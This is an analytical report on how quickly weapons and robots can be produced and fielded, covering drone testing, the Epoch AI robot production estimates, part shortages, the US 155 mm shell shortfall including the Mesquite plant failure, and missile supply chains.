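LUCAS, an American attack drone, went from contract to combat in less than a year. SpektreWorks, a small firm that may have as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and US forces used the drone in the war with Iran. SpektreWorks had copied it from Iran's Shahed, which Russia had already used in huge numbers against Ukraine. The contract came from a programme for buying and fielding new technology, so much of the design work had probably happened before the contract was awarded. LUCAS is good evidence that a simple weapon can reach combat quickly once its basic design has been proven, but weaker evidence that an original one can.

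The Pentagon's Replicator programme had much less success with cheap drones. In 2023 it promised to deliver several thousand attritable systems (weapons cheap enough to lose in large numbers) within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds, most of them Switchblade attack drones that cost about $100,000 each. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause. The programme had to use the armed services' existing contracts, a committee of the services chose the aircraft, and separate offices managed the Switchblade's airframe and its munition. Limited manufacturing capacity also held the programme back. A better drone design would not have removed any of these obstacles.

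The Switchblade also shows the danger of testing too little. Its early tests had not prepared it for the heavy jamming in Ukraine, where it performed poorly. Each one costs $100,000, so such failures are expensive. Ukraine can take more risks with its own drones, many of which cost less than $1,000. It has cut the time for testing and approving unmanned systems from an average of one to two years before 2022 to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a new system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it".

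Reliability testing is also more affordable with cheap weapons. The 29 straight successes needed to establish 90% reliability would use up about $13,000 worth of drones at $448 each, the price of the guided Ukrainian drone described earlier. With Switchblades they would cost $2.9 million. A unit that flies hundreds of drones a week collects this kind of evidence in its normal work, under real jamming and in real weather. Because nobody is on board and usually only the drone is lost in a failed attack, commanders can accept a failure rate that would ground a piloted aircraft.

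AI should help most with weapons of this kind, because each redesign can be tested quickly. If a new version takes two weeks to design and two weeks to test, cutting the design time to a day raises the number of versions a team can test in a year from 13 to about 24. The same saving would barely shorten the schedule for a fighter that needs years of trials.

Testing weapons in combat has limits, even for cheap weapons. A faulty drone that picks its own targets can kill friendly troops or civilians before anyone notices the fault. Combat testing is also unsuitable for a missile interceptor that must work the first time, because a failure could let a missile through to a city. A force at peace has no enemy to jam its drones, so it has to rely on exercises and simulations or send its weapons to another country's war.

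## How quickly can new factories and robot production lines be built?

A weapon that has passed its tests still needs a factory. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask how quickly the world could make robots if they suddenly became able to do most manual work. They estimate that a company can build a large assembly plant in China in six to nine months at best. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, although converting an existing car plant may take only six to ten months.

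Epoch AI's April 2026 report covers humanoids, four-legged robots, robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones. Drones already carry out most strikes in Ukraine, and the other types could scout, carry supplies or work in weapons plants. Making robots is also a fair proxy for making new weapons, because both combine motors, sensors, precision parts and electronics. But robots need no explosives, so they are a poor guide to how fast a country can fill shells or missiles.

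In their estimates, Denain and Rivière assume that AI supplies a much better product and that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. They do not model a superintelligent AI directing it. They also leave out robots that build more robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production.

### Robot output today

The table gives Denain and Rivière's estimates of output in 2025 and of the doubling time, which is how long yearly output takes to double on the trend from 2022 to 2025. The last column gives the factor by which output grows each year, which is 2^(12/*d*) for a doubling time of *d* months.

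| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4-fold |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3-fold |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09-fold |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 1.22-fold |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.29-fold |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Newer figures for robotic arms are slightly higher. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and 354,000 of them went to China, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029, so it foresees no sudden acceleration.

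Humanoids have the fastest growth but the least reliable trend. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most customers have also bought humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots cannot yet do much useful work, so these purchases are a poor guide to demand for more capable robots. If the trend continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but Denain and Rivière call this figure much more speculative than their other projections. The market research firm IDC expects sales of a little over 750,000 a year by 2030, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026).

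The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable. Customers buy them for inspection, security and surveillance, and Chinese makers have cut the price of a basic model to about $1,600, more than 90% below what the American pioneer Boston Dynamics charges.

Humanoid robot output has kept growing quickly since the Epoch report, though estimates differ. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts global shipments at about 19,100, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) at more than 22,000, and IDC at nearly 25,000. The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

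Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a humanoid. The Chinese maker Unitree says it has produced around 18,000 to date, not counting robots on wheels, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). The International Federation of Robotics, which counts only robots taller than 140 centimetres, gives a figure of about 7,000 for 2025, less than half of Epoch's total.

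The three lower counts imply that shipments grew 3.7- to 5.3-fold in a year, doubling every five to six months. That matches the earlier trend, but the mix of customers has not changed much. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of the robots still went to entertainment, research and training-data collection. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. Many humanoids also need a person to control them remotely, according to the federation's press release, republished by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

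### What takes the time in building a plant

Builders first prepare the ground, pour the foundations and put up the structure, with its power supply and ventilation. Denain and Rivière consider setting up the production line inside to be the bigger job. Engineers install the machines, then qualify them by making trial parts, measuring them and adjusting each machine until it produces good parts every time. They also work out the order of assembly, the checks at each station and what to do with faulty units. Meanwhile the company hires workers, and it can train them during construction because most of the jobs need no advanced skills.

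The Chinese humanoid maker AgiBot, which had made 20,000 robots by September 2026, similarly separates building a laboratory prototype from designing a product for mass production and from setting up supply chains and quality control. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), the company calls these "entirely separate challenges".

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai is the main example of fast construction. Denain and Rivière chose it because assembling a car is more like assembling a humanoid robot than most factory work is. They say the plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, while Tesla's *TSLA Update Letter 2019 3Q* (2019) says it took 10 months to build. Chinese factories more usually take 10 to 12 months.

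Tesla's Shanghai plant took much longer to reach full production than to deliver its first cars. The Shanghai government's *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory marks 3m vehicle production milestone* (2024) dates the groundbreaking to January 2019 and the first deliveries to 30 December that year. The plant finished its millionth car in August 2022 and its two millionth in September 2023. It averaged about 32,000 cars a month for the first million and about 77,000 for the second. Tesla enlarged the plant during those years and the pandemic interrupted production, so learning explains only part of the slow start. Still, a navy that needed thousands of missiles from a new plant would have to allow for a similarly gradual rise in output.

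Ford was still converting its 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles when Denain and Rivière published their claim that the conversion took eight to ten months. Goodlede's *Kentucky factory that built gas cars for 70 years is now EV-only* notes that Ford called the work complete on 13 August 2026, then corrected itself and said it was still under way. By then the company had removed 25,000 tons of equipment and poured concrete across 230,000 square feet. Compton (2026), in *Inside Ford’s $2B overhaul of its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant*, puts the cost at $2 billion and the start of truck production in 2027.

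According to 中财网's *福特20亿工厂改造按计划推进 2027推3万美元电动卡车* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, Ford plans to build prototypes in the first quarter of 2027 and deliver trucks to customers in the second half, at least ten months after the August announcement. Eight to ten months may be a fair estimate for refitting the building, but it is too short for the whole path to a finished product. This is a hard conversion because the truck is new and Ford is replacing the traditional moving line with three branches that build separate parts of the truck and then join. A company that used its existing line to make a simpler product could move faster.

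Even the shortest of these times is at least as long as the present AI lead of about six months. If an American company started building a typical Western plant on the day the US gained such a lead, the plant would open about a year and a half after the lead had ended. AI might shorten process design and some of the adjustment of machines, since engineers can rehearse both in simulation. It would do less to shorten the wait for machine tools. A plant can also open without a working production line, as the US Army found with its new shell plant in Texas.

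### Ten million humanoids a year

Denain and Rivière estimate what it would take to make 10 million humanoids a year, about 600 times the output of 2025. They start from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant owned by the American company Agility Robotics. RoboFab now makes only 150 to 500 humanoids a year, but Agility's target is 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume the plant could reach 60% of that target, which is 6,000 a year, or about 0.09 robots per square foot. That is reasonable for a mature plant, since car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, but RoboFab would have to raise its output at least twelvefold to get there.

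At that density, 10 million robots need about 110 million square feet (ten square kilometres) of floor, as much as 37 Louisville plants. Denain and Rivière equate this to about 20 plants on the scale of Tesla's factory in Texas, and allow 2,000 construction workers for each, or 40,000 in all. Companies could build the plants at the same time, so building 20 need not take much longer than building one, provided there are enough machine tools and experienced engineers for all of them.

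The number of people needed to run the plants is much less certain. Battery factories need about as many people to run as to build, which would mean 40,000. Car plants need two to three times as many to run as to build, which would mean 80,000 to 120,000. RoboFab's plan is for 500 staff, and the same number of staff per square foot across 110 million square feet would mean nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière exclude this last figure because larger plants need fewer people per robot. That is probably true, but their range still depends on humanoid plants becoming as efficient as plants in far older industries. None of the figures includes the workers who make the parts.

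### The parts that would run out first

World industry makes about 7 billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year, so even a hundredfold rise in humanoid production would hardly strain the supply of either. The tightest constraint on production is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers.

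Denain and Rivière distinguish three types of reducer. Planetary reducers carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs, cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and strain wave reducers are compact enough for wrists and fingers. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 fairly simple humanoids at six each. They also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at four each, and 12 million strain wave reducers, enough for a million.

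These limits assume that humanoids get every reducer in the world, so the practical limits are lower. Counterpoint Research expects more than 50,000 humanoid shipments in 2026, about 3.1 times as many as in 2025. At that rate of growth, shipments would be close to 500,000 in 2028.

A maker that solved the reducer shortage would soon run into shortages of other parts. For each part, the table shows how many humanoids today's supply could equip and how much supply would have to grow to make 10 million humanoids a year.

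| Part | Humanoids a year from today's supply | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 10-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| High-resolution encoders (position sensors) | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 6.7-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 2.7-fold |
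| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.2-fold |

The true supply of sensors, screws and motors is probably larger, because makers publish little about their output. Demand for parts depends heavily on robot design. Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand. If much of the industry copied this design, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more, and today's suppliers may not be able to make enough of the tiny ones that fingers need. But robots for warehouses and light assembly can use simple grippers. Better software has already let some grippers do quite delicate work, so a lead in AI could directly ease a shortage of hardware.

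Reducers are also much easier to make than computer chips. Their tolerances are micrometres rather than nanometres, and the factories need no clean rooms. Chinese makers are investing heavily and accept lower profits than their Japanese rivals. They are also near the companies that assemble robots, so they can revise designs quickly. Denain and Rivière expect existing plans to double reducer output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. They think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible after a large jump in demand, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

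### How fast output grew in past emergencies

Denain and Rivière look at past demand shocks (sudden large rises in orders) to see how fast an industry would respond to almost unlimited orders, which counting parts cannot show. They estimate the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock, then divide the second factor by the first to get the acceleration. American fighter production, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the war and 2.8-fold a year during it, an acceleration of 2.2.

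| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
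| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take annual growth of 1.4- to 2.2-fold as the range of the most comparable cases, which leaves out rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. Rubber started from almost nothing and still took four years to become a large industry, despite enormous government spending. The drone figure of 1.32-fold a year looks far too low, because the same report describes Ukraine's producers as going from small workshops to more than 2 million drones a year. The figure may include a large civilian market that the war hardly affected.

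Denain and Rivière apply the range to robots by multiplying current yearly growth by the acceleration. Quadruped output now grows 2.3-fold a year. An acceleration of 1.4 would raise that to 3.2-fold, a doubling time of about seven months, and an acceleration of 2.2 would raise it to just over fivefold, a doubling time of about five months. For drones, wheeled robots and robotic arms, they give doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

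They then suppose the shock comes at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds a year. Three years of accelerated growth would bring output at the end of 2030 to 10–30 million humanoids and 15–60 million quadrupeds a year. Drones and wheeled robots could each reach 150–600 million a year.

The upper figures for humanoids require faster growth than any product in the table achieved. Going from 200,000 a year to 30 million in three years means growing 5.3-fold every year, compared with 4.65-fold for synthetic rubber and 4.47-fold for American tanks. Even reaching 10 million would take 3.7-fold growth every year. The method assumes that a shock multiplies an industry's existing growth rate, so it gives an extreme forecast for a product that is already growing quickly. A shock might instead push most industries towards a similar maximum pace, in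 which case humanoid production would speed up by less than the method predicts.

The table also contains only products whose output rose, so it cannot show how often output fails to rise when orders surge. It cannot show which part or machine would limit robot production, or whether anyone could have gone faster. Denain and Rivière are unsure whether the historical cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic. Robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would attract far more money than any product in the table. But wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, and robot companies will not have that power over their suppliers.

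### Output by the end of 2030

Finally, Denain and Rivière combine the historical growth rates with the limits on factories and parts. They still assume a shock at the end of 2027 and estimate yearly output three years later.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible but harder | Would need unusual luck or very fast growth in parts | From past shocks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million | 10–30 million |
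| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million | 15–60 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion | 150–600 million |

The estimates for humanoids are lower than those from past shocks because companies would spend much of 2028 building plants and waiting for reducers, which leaves about two years of production at full speed. The lowest range needs no more reducers than existing plans would supply, so it is cautious if demand jumps.

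The higher ranges for humanoids and quadrupeds may not be possible together, because each limit on parts assumes that one type of robot gets the whole supply. Ten million humanoids with six planetary reducers each and 15 million quadrupeds with four each would need 120 million planetary reducers a year. That is 40 times today's output, and Denain and Rivière consider at most a 30-fold increase plausible. A country that wanted millions of both robot workers and robot scouts would have to choose between them or find designs that use fewer gears.

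Most of these delays do not apply to drones. They need no precision reducers, and Ukraine's workshops showed that production can rise before anyone has built a large factory. The first shortages would probably be of propellers, which are easy to make, and possibly of chips. If production accelerated from the first day as it did in past shocks, yearly drone output would be between a third and two-thirds higher after six months, while a humanoid maker would still be waiting for its first new plant. At the bottom of the achievable range, the world would make 100 million drones a year, and 2% of that would equal everything Ukraine built in 2024. These estimates count only the aircraft, and each attack drone also needs an explosive charge.

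## Why did Western shell production miss its targets after 2022?

The US Army planned to make 100,000 artillery shells a month by October 2025, but in March 2026 it was making 36,000. The main reason was a shortage of steel shell bodies. A new factory in Texas was supposed to supply 30,000 a month but had not made one the Army could use. Explosives and propellants were scarce too, and the American plant meant to ease the TNT shortage is not due to be finished until 2029.

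The 155 mm shell is the standard round for NATO howitzers. The current American model, the M795, has been in the inventory since 1999, so nobody had to design or test a new weapon. The need was also urgent. Ukraine was firing about 8,000 of these shells a day, according to *A Texas factory cost nearly $500 million* (White, 2026). At that rate, the roughly 14,000 shells America was making each month in early 2022 would have lasted less than two days. Shell production therefore shows how long it takes to order and make a weapon that has already been designed.

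### How a shell is made

The steel arrives in Pennsylvania from Ohio as 2,000-pound bars. Workers at the Army's Scranton plant cut the bars into blocks called billets, heat them and forge them into tubes. *Scranton Army Ammunition Plant Manufactures and Ships Large-Caliber Ammunition Metal Parts* (Hansen, 2020) describes the later steps. Inspectors measure the tubes at about 1,700°F (930°C), let them cool for four hours on an underground conveyor and measure them again. Machines then shape each tube and press one end into a nose. After heat treatment, a final round of machining brings the shell body to within thousandths of an inch of its intended size.

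A second plant melts the explosive, usually TNT, pours it into the body, and assembles and packs the shell. Gunners also need a fuze to set off the shell, a propelling charge to drive it out of the barrel and a primer to light that charge. The scarcest of these items limits how many rounds an army can fire. An army with 100,000 filled shells but only 40,000 propelling charges can fire 40,000 rounds.

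### The inspector general's count

The Pentagon's Inspector General published the fullest account of the shortfall in July 2026, *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition*. The Army spent $4.5 billion on 155 mm production between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver's summary of the report in Stars and Stripes. Output rose from 14,000 shells a month to 36,000 in about four years, or 1.27-fold a year. Denain and Rivière put the growth of American and European shell output combined at 1.7-fold a year.

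The United States gave Ukraine more than 3 million shells. Replacing them would take about seven years if production ran at 36,000 a month, or two and a half years at 100,000 a month, even if American forces fired none in training.

The inspector general identified shell bodies as the limiting factor because the plants that fill them can work faster than the plants that make them. The table shows monthly output of shell bodies, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal*.

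| Plant | Planned | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

Mesquite accounts for a little over half of the shortfall of 55,000 shell bodies. Most of the rest should have come from Scranton, where the Army had trouble upgrading the equipment. Scranton's output in March 2026 was no higher than the capacity Hansen gave for its 155 mm line in 2020.

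In June 2025 the Army had reported a higher output of 40,000 a month, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo, 2025) noted that this figure had not changed for nearly a year. The Pennsylvania plants were already making 36,000 shell bodies a month in August 2024, according to ABC News' *Pennsylvania ammo plant boosts production of key artillery shell*, and their combined output was the same in March 2026. Most likely, production levelled off in mid-2024 and 40,000 was a rounded figure or a good month, though a real fall of 4,000 is also possible.

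Brent Ingraham, the Army's head of acquisition, gave an even higher number in February 2026, when he told Congress that the Army could make 56,000 a month. Breaking Defense's *Army official ‘not happy’ as Mesquite facility’s 155mm production lags* (2026) reports the figure without a breakdown. It equals the combined planned output of Scranton and Wilkes-Barre, so Ingraham may have meant capacity. The number of bodies made in March also exceeded the number of finished rounds by 10,000. Ingersoll makes about that many bodies, and they may not yet have reached the filling plants in large numbers.

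### What went wrong at Mesquite

General Dynamics, which runs Scranton, won the contract for the Mesquite plant in November 2022. It proposed flow-forming instead of copying Scranton's methods. In flow-forming, a machine spins a steel tube at high speed and squeezes it longer and thinner. The Turkish company Repkon had a complete production line ready to sell, and Army officials expected adapting this line to be faster than buying new equipment made for the M795.

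Repkon had designed the line for the M107, an older shell made of a different steel. Nobody had shown that it could shape the steel of the M795, according to ProPublica's *Fiasco in the Factory* (2026), which drew on interviews with 36 current or former employees of the White House, the Pentagon, the Army or General Dynamics. Repkon said other countries were using its machines, but it cited its customers' privacy and would not let the Americans inspect the machines at work. The Army ordered three lines anyway, although General Dynamics had proposed only one.

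General Dynamics missed its first milestones within seven months. In April 2024 it failed to hold a first article test, in which a new line must show that its products meet the specification. The plant opened the next month anyway. The flow-forming machine often cracked the steel, and the presses misshaped nearly every shell. Robot arms caught fire, dropped blocks of steel and smashed into other machines. Repkon's staff would not share the passwords for important equipment, which made faults harder to trace. General Dynamics said ProPublica's reporting mischaracterised events, but did not say which details were wrong. The inspector general independently confirmed that the plant had produced no acceptable parts.

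The inspector general put the Army's spending on the plant at $469 million, while the Army gave ProPublica a figure of $533 million. The Army halted work on two of the three lines in August 2025 and lifted the order in April 2026. General Dynamics is now investing $200 million of its own money and replacing most of Repkon's equipment with conventional machines. It expects to start production in 2027, and the Army expects 20,000 shells a month. Other suppliers are supposed to provide a further 9,000 by December 2028. Firat Gezen, the executive who proposed the Repkon line, still defends it as "the fastest option available", but the plant will have taken at least four years from contract to first usable shell.

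Repkon could have tried the flow-forming step on a few pieces of the newer steel before shipping anything, and that could have exposed the problem much earlier. The Army says formal testing was impossible until all the machinery was in place, but that may be true only of a test of the whole line. AI might have predicted the cracks from data on the steel and the machine, if Repkon had been willing to share its data.

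General Dynamics has now turned to AI to fix its Mesquite plant. Its new partner, a three-year-old company called Deterrence, promises factories that learn and adapt by themselves. Deterrence has never had a Pentagon contract, and ProPublica found nothing on its website to show that it had ever helped manufacture anything. If Mesquite starts production in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much AI helped, because the conventional machines already work in Scranton.

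### Explosives and propellants

When the Mesquite plant opened, Major General John Reim, who ran the Army's ammunition programmes, thought the supply of shell bodies had caught up and that production was now limited by energetics (explosives and propellants), according to Roaten's *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*. Mesquite's failure made shell bodies the limit again. If the plants making them had met their targets, the Army would probably have run short of propelling charges instead.

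Chemical plants make TNT by treating toluene, a liquid obtained mostly from oil, with nitric and sulphuric acid. The United States has not made TNT since 1986. Before the war the Army bought it from Ukraine and Russia, and it has since approved suppliers in Poland, Australia and India. An M795 artillery shell holds about 11 kilograms of explosive, so making 100,000 shells a month takes about 1,100 tonnes.

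In November 2024 the Army ordered a TNT plant in Kentucky from Repkon's American offshoot, now called Paligen. The original completion date was November 2028, according to Army Technology. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army commits $404M to build its first TNT plant* gives the new date as 15 February 2029. The plant will need only about 50 permanent workers, Newsday reports, so replacing them with robots would add little to its output. AI could help more by speeding up the plant's design and construction.

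Nitrocellulose, the main ingredient of most gun propellants, is cellulose treated with similar acids. The cellulose comes from wood pulp or from cotton linters, the short fibres left on cotton seeds, and European makers have bought most of their linters from China. Different propellants need different grades. Reim said in October 2025 that the United States could not make the grade it needed and was importing it from France, the Czech Republic, South Korea and Canada (Breaking Defense, *Army ‘hitting stride’ with 155mm production*, 2025).

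The Army's modern propelling charge, the M232, also contains nitroguanidine, another energetic chemical. The Army's supplier map, in NDIA's *155mm Artillery Munition System & Suppliers*, lists a single source for nitroguanidine, a plant in the German town of Trostberg. The map lists two suppliers for the small supplementary charge inside each shell. An explosion at one of them, Accurate Energetic Systems in Tennessee, killed 16 people in October 2025 (Eggers, 2026, *Tennessee became the face of the nation's deadliest 21st century explosion*).

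To get around the nitrocellulose shortage, the Army brought back the M119A2, an older charge that uses a different grade of nitrocellulose. Nobody had made this charge for more than 20 years, but the Army knew the design worked. General Dynamics won a contract for a plant in Marion, Illinois, in September 2023 and made the first 5,000 charges within 11 months, according to *JPEO A&A and industry open new 155mm production facility in Illinois* (Dawoud, 2024). The plant can make up to 33,000 a month, enough for a third of the Army's target.

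### Europe's record

In March 2023 EU governments promised Ukraine a million shells within a year. They delivered about half of them by the deadline and reached the million around the end of 2024. Some of the shells came from existing stocks, so the deliveries are a poor measure of production.

The EU's Act in Support of Ammunition Production followed in July 2023. It provided €500 million to help companies expand, with the aim of raising capacity to 2 million shells a year by the end of 2025. The European Commission put about three-quarters of the money for industrial projects into explosives and propellant powder, which it considered the main bottlenecks. It announced the 31 selected projects in March 2024, two years after the invasion.

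The German company Rheinmetall built a new shell plant at Unterlüß in about 18 months, from February 2024 to August 2025. It planned to make 25,000 shells there in 2025, 140,000 in 2026 and 350,000 a year from 2027. The 2027 rate is about 29,000 a month, nearly the same as Mesquite's original target. Rheinmetall's plan allowed about three years from groundbreaking to full output, even though the company already had an ammunition works on the site and could count on large German orders.

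Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, said in 2025 that Europe would be able to make 2 million shells a year by the end of that year, up from 300,000 before the war. If he was right, Europe expanded much faster than the United States. But officials and companies have mostly published capacities and targets, which can be far above output, as Ingraham's 56,000 probably was. In 2024 industry sources told RFE/RL journalists that Europe's true capacity was well below the million a year the Commission was claiming. Europe's output in 2025 and 2026 is therefore much less certain than America's.

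### Which delays could better planning have removed?

Late orders are the easiest delay to measure. The table shows the number of months from Russia's invasion in February 2022 to each American contract, and from the contract to a result. Some results are only planned so far.

| Project | Invasion to contract | Contract to result |
|---|---|---|
| Shell bodies, Ingersoll | 9 months | Up to 40 months, to about 10,000 a month |
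| Shell bodies, Mesquite | 9 months | At least 49 months, to the first usable shell (planned) |
| Propelling charges, Marion | 19 months | 11 months, to the first 5,000 charges |
| TNT, Kentucky | 33 months | 51 months, to completion (planned) |

The Army waited even longer to order a new artillery complex at its Iowa plant. It awarded the $635 million contract in August 2025, 42 months after the invasion (Chambers, 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*).

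If the Army had ordered the TNT plant in March 2022 and construction had taken the same 51 months, the plant would have been ready in June 2026. That is 32 months sooner than now planned but eight months after the deadline for 100,000 shells. Foreign TNT can cover part of the shortfall, but other countries are buying from the same few plants.

Part of the delay came from waiting for money. *Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production* (Hurd, 2023) reports that in November 2023 Doug Bush, then the Army's head of acquisition, said the 100,000 goal depended largely on Congress approving a request that included $3.1 billion for 155 mm shells. Emergency powers can shorten some of these delays, but haste also contributed to the problems at Mesquite. Congress had waived the usual rules on competition, and the Army awarded the work without considering rival proposals. A competition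 would have taken longer but might have produced a working plant.

The lack of suppliers was also a planning failure, though better analysis alone would probably not have fixed it. The Army's 2022 modernisation plan already included a nitrocellulose facility in Virginia, and everyone involved knew that America made no TNT. An AI planner would have reached the same conclusions sooner and in more detail, but somebody would still have had to pay for plants that would have little to do in peacetime.

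Ingersoll illustrates the remaining delays better than Mesquite does. Its contract dates from the same week in November 2022, according to Defense Daily, and it produced usable shell bodies. Yet in March 2026 it was still making only two-thirds of its planned number. Reim said that the new plants depended on equipment from specialised makers with limited capacity and long backlogs, and that safety and performance tests added more time. Urbaniak (2025) reports in *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production* that the filling plant in Camden, Arkansas, opened in April 2025, two years after construction began. Camden, a new plant in Kansas and the modernised one in Iowa should together bring filling capacity to 140,000 shells a month by December 2027.

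A country fighting for survival might increase shell production faster. The United States was supplying someone else's war, and the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Replenishment and Management of 155mm High Explosive Ammunition* (2024) found that the Army and Marine Corps still had enough shells for their own needs. American leaders therefore had less reason to disrupt civilian industry or accept higher risks.

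Governments can avoid the 51-month wait for a TNT plant by building it before they need it. They don't need to know which weapons AI will design, because most new shells, missiles and attack drones will still need explosives. It is harder to prepare the machines that shape a particular weapon in advance. Reim said the Army had been wrong "100 percent of the time" about what the next war would need, and he wanted plants that could switch between products. Mesquite was the showpiece for that idea, with lines meant to make everything from 60 mm mortar rounds to 155 mm shells.

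## Why does it take years to make more missiles?

The last missile in a typical yearly American order reaches the forces more than four years after the Pentagon asks Congress for the money. Missiles contain parts that only one or two firms make, and for decades the Pentagon bought too few missiles to give those firms a reason to grow.

### What a missile adds to a shell

Unlike an ordinary shell, a guided missile needs a seeker, a computer, its own engine, and fins or small thrusters for steering. The PAC-3 MSE, the newest interceptor for the Patriot air defence system, must hit an incoming missile directly instead of exploding near it, so its seeker and steering have to be extremely precise.

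Lockheed Martin assembles the PAC-3 MSE interceptor in Arkansas and delivered 620 in 2025. Boeing makes all the interceptor's radar seekers at one plant in Alabama, which delivered 650 to 700 that year, according to *Scaling Patriot Production*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute analysis. Lockheed's existing tooling could produce 2,000 interceptors a year in a surge, according to Pentagon budget documents, but the seekers delivered in 2025 were enough for only about a third of that.

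Boeing and the motor makers have suppliers of their own, who in turn buy from others. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) cites an estimate that 1,000 lower-tier firms supply the materials and parts for solid rocket motors. It also cites a 2010s Pentagon study of 35 important munitions, which found that 98% of the critical components in the second and third tiers of their supply chains had only one supplier each.

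The commercial chips in a missile go out of production long before the missile does, so the manufacturer must either buy a lifetime's stock in advance or redesign the circuit and test it again. AI could probably speed up the redesign a good deal.

### How a rocket motor is made

Workers first line a steel or carbon-fibre casing with insulation. In another building they mix ammonium perchlorate, a salt that supplies oxygen, with aluminium powder and a liquid rubber that binds the two. They run the mixer by remote control because a spark could set off the batch. They then cast the thick mixture into the casing around a metal core, usually under vacuum to keep out air bubbles.

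The motor next spends days in an oven or heated pit while the rubber sets, a step called curing. Technicians then pull out the core, leaving a channel whose shape controls how fast the propellant burns. Inspectors X-ray the motor for cracks, bubbles and places where the propellant has come away from the casing. A crack gives the flame more surface to burn, and the extra pressure can burst the motor. The maker also fires sample motors on a test stand.

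FPRI puts the lead time of a PAC-3 MSE at 24 months for the missile and 30 months for its motor, and attributes this to long curing times and the years needed to approve a new supplier. Curing takes days or at most a few weeks, so it can explain only a small part of the 30 months. Most of that time is probably spent waiting for chemicals, casings and a place in the production queue. Curing does limit output, because each motor takes up oven space. An oven that holds ten motors for ten days can cure only 365 a year, though a firm can buy more ovens.

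Few firms make these motors or their ingredients. For more than two decades, American motor makers had one domestic source of ammonium perchlorate, American Pacific in Utah. Mergers also left only two American makers of motors for non-nuclear missiles, Northrop Grumman and Aerojet Rocketdyne, which is now part of L3Harris. Aerojet Rocketdyne supplies motors for the Patriot, THAAD, Tomahawk and Standard missiles, so a problem at that company can delay all four.

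Several start-ups have entered the business since 2022. *Slow Burn* (Hoffmann, 2026) argues that whether they increase the supply depends largely on qualification, which means proving that a new motor is fit for a particular missile. This usually involves test-firing the motor hot, cold and after rough handling.

### When the stocks will recover

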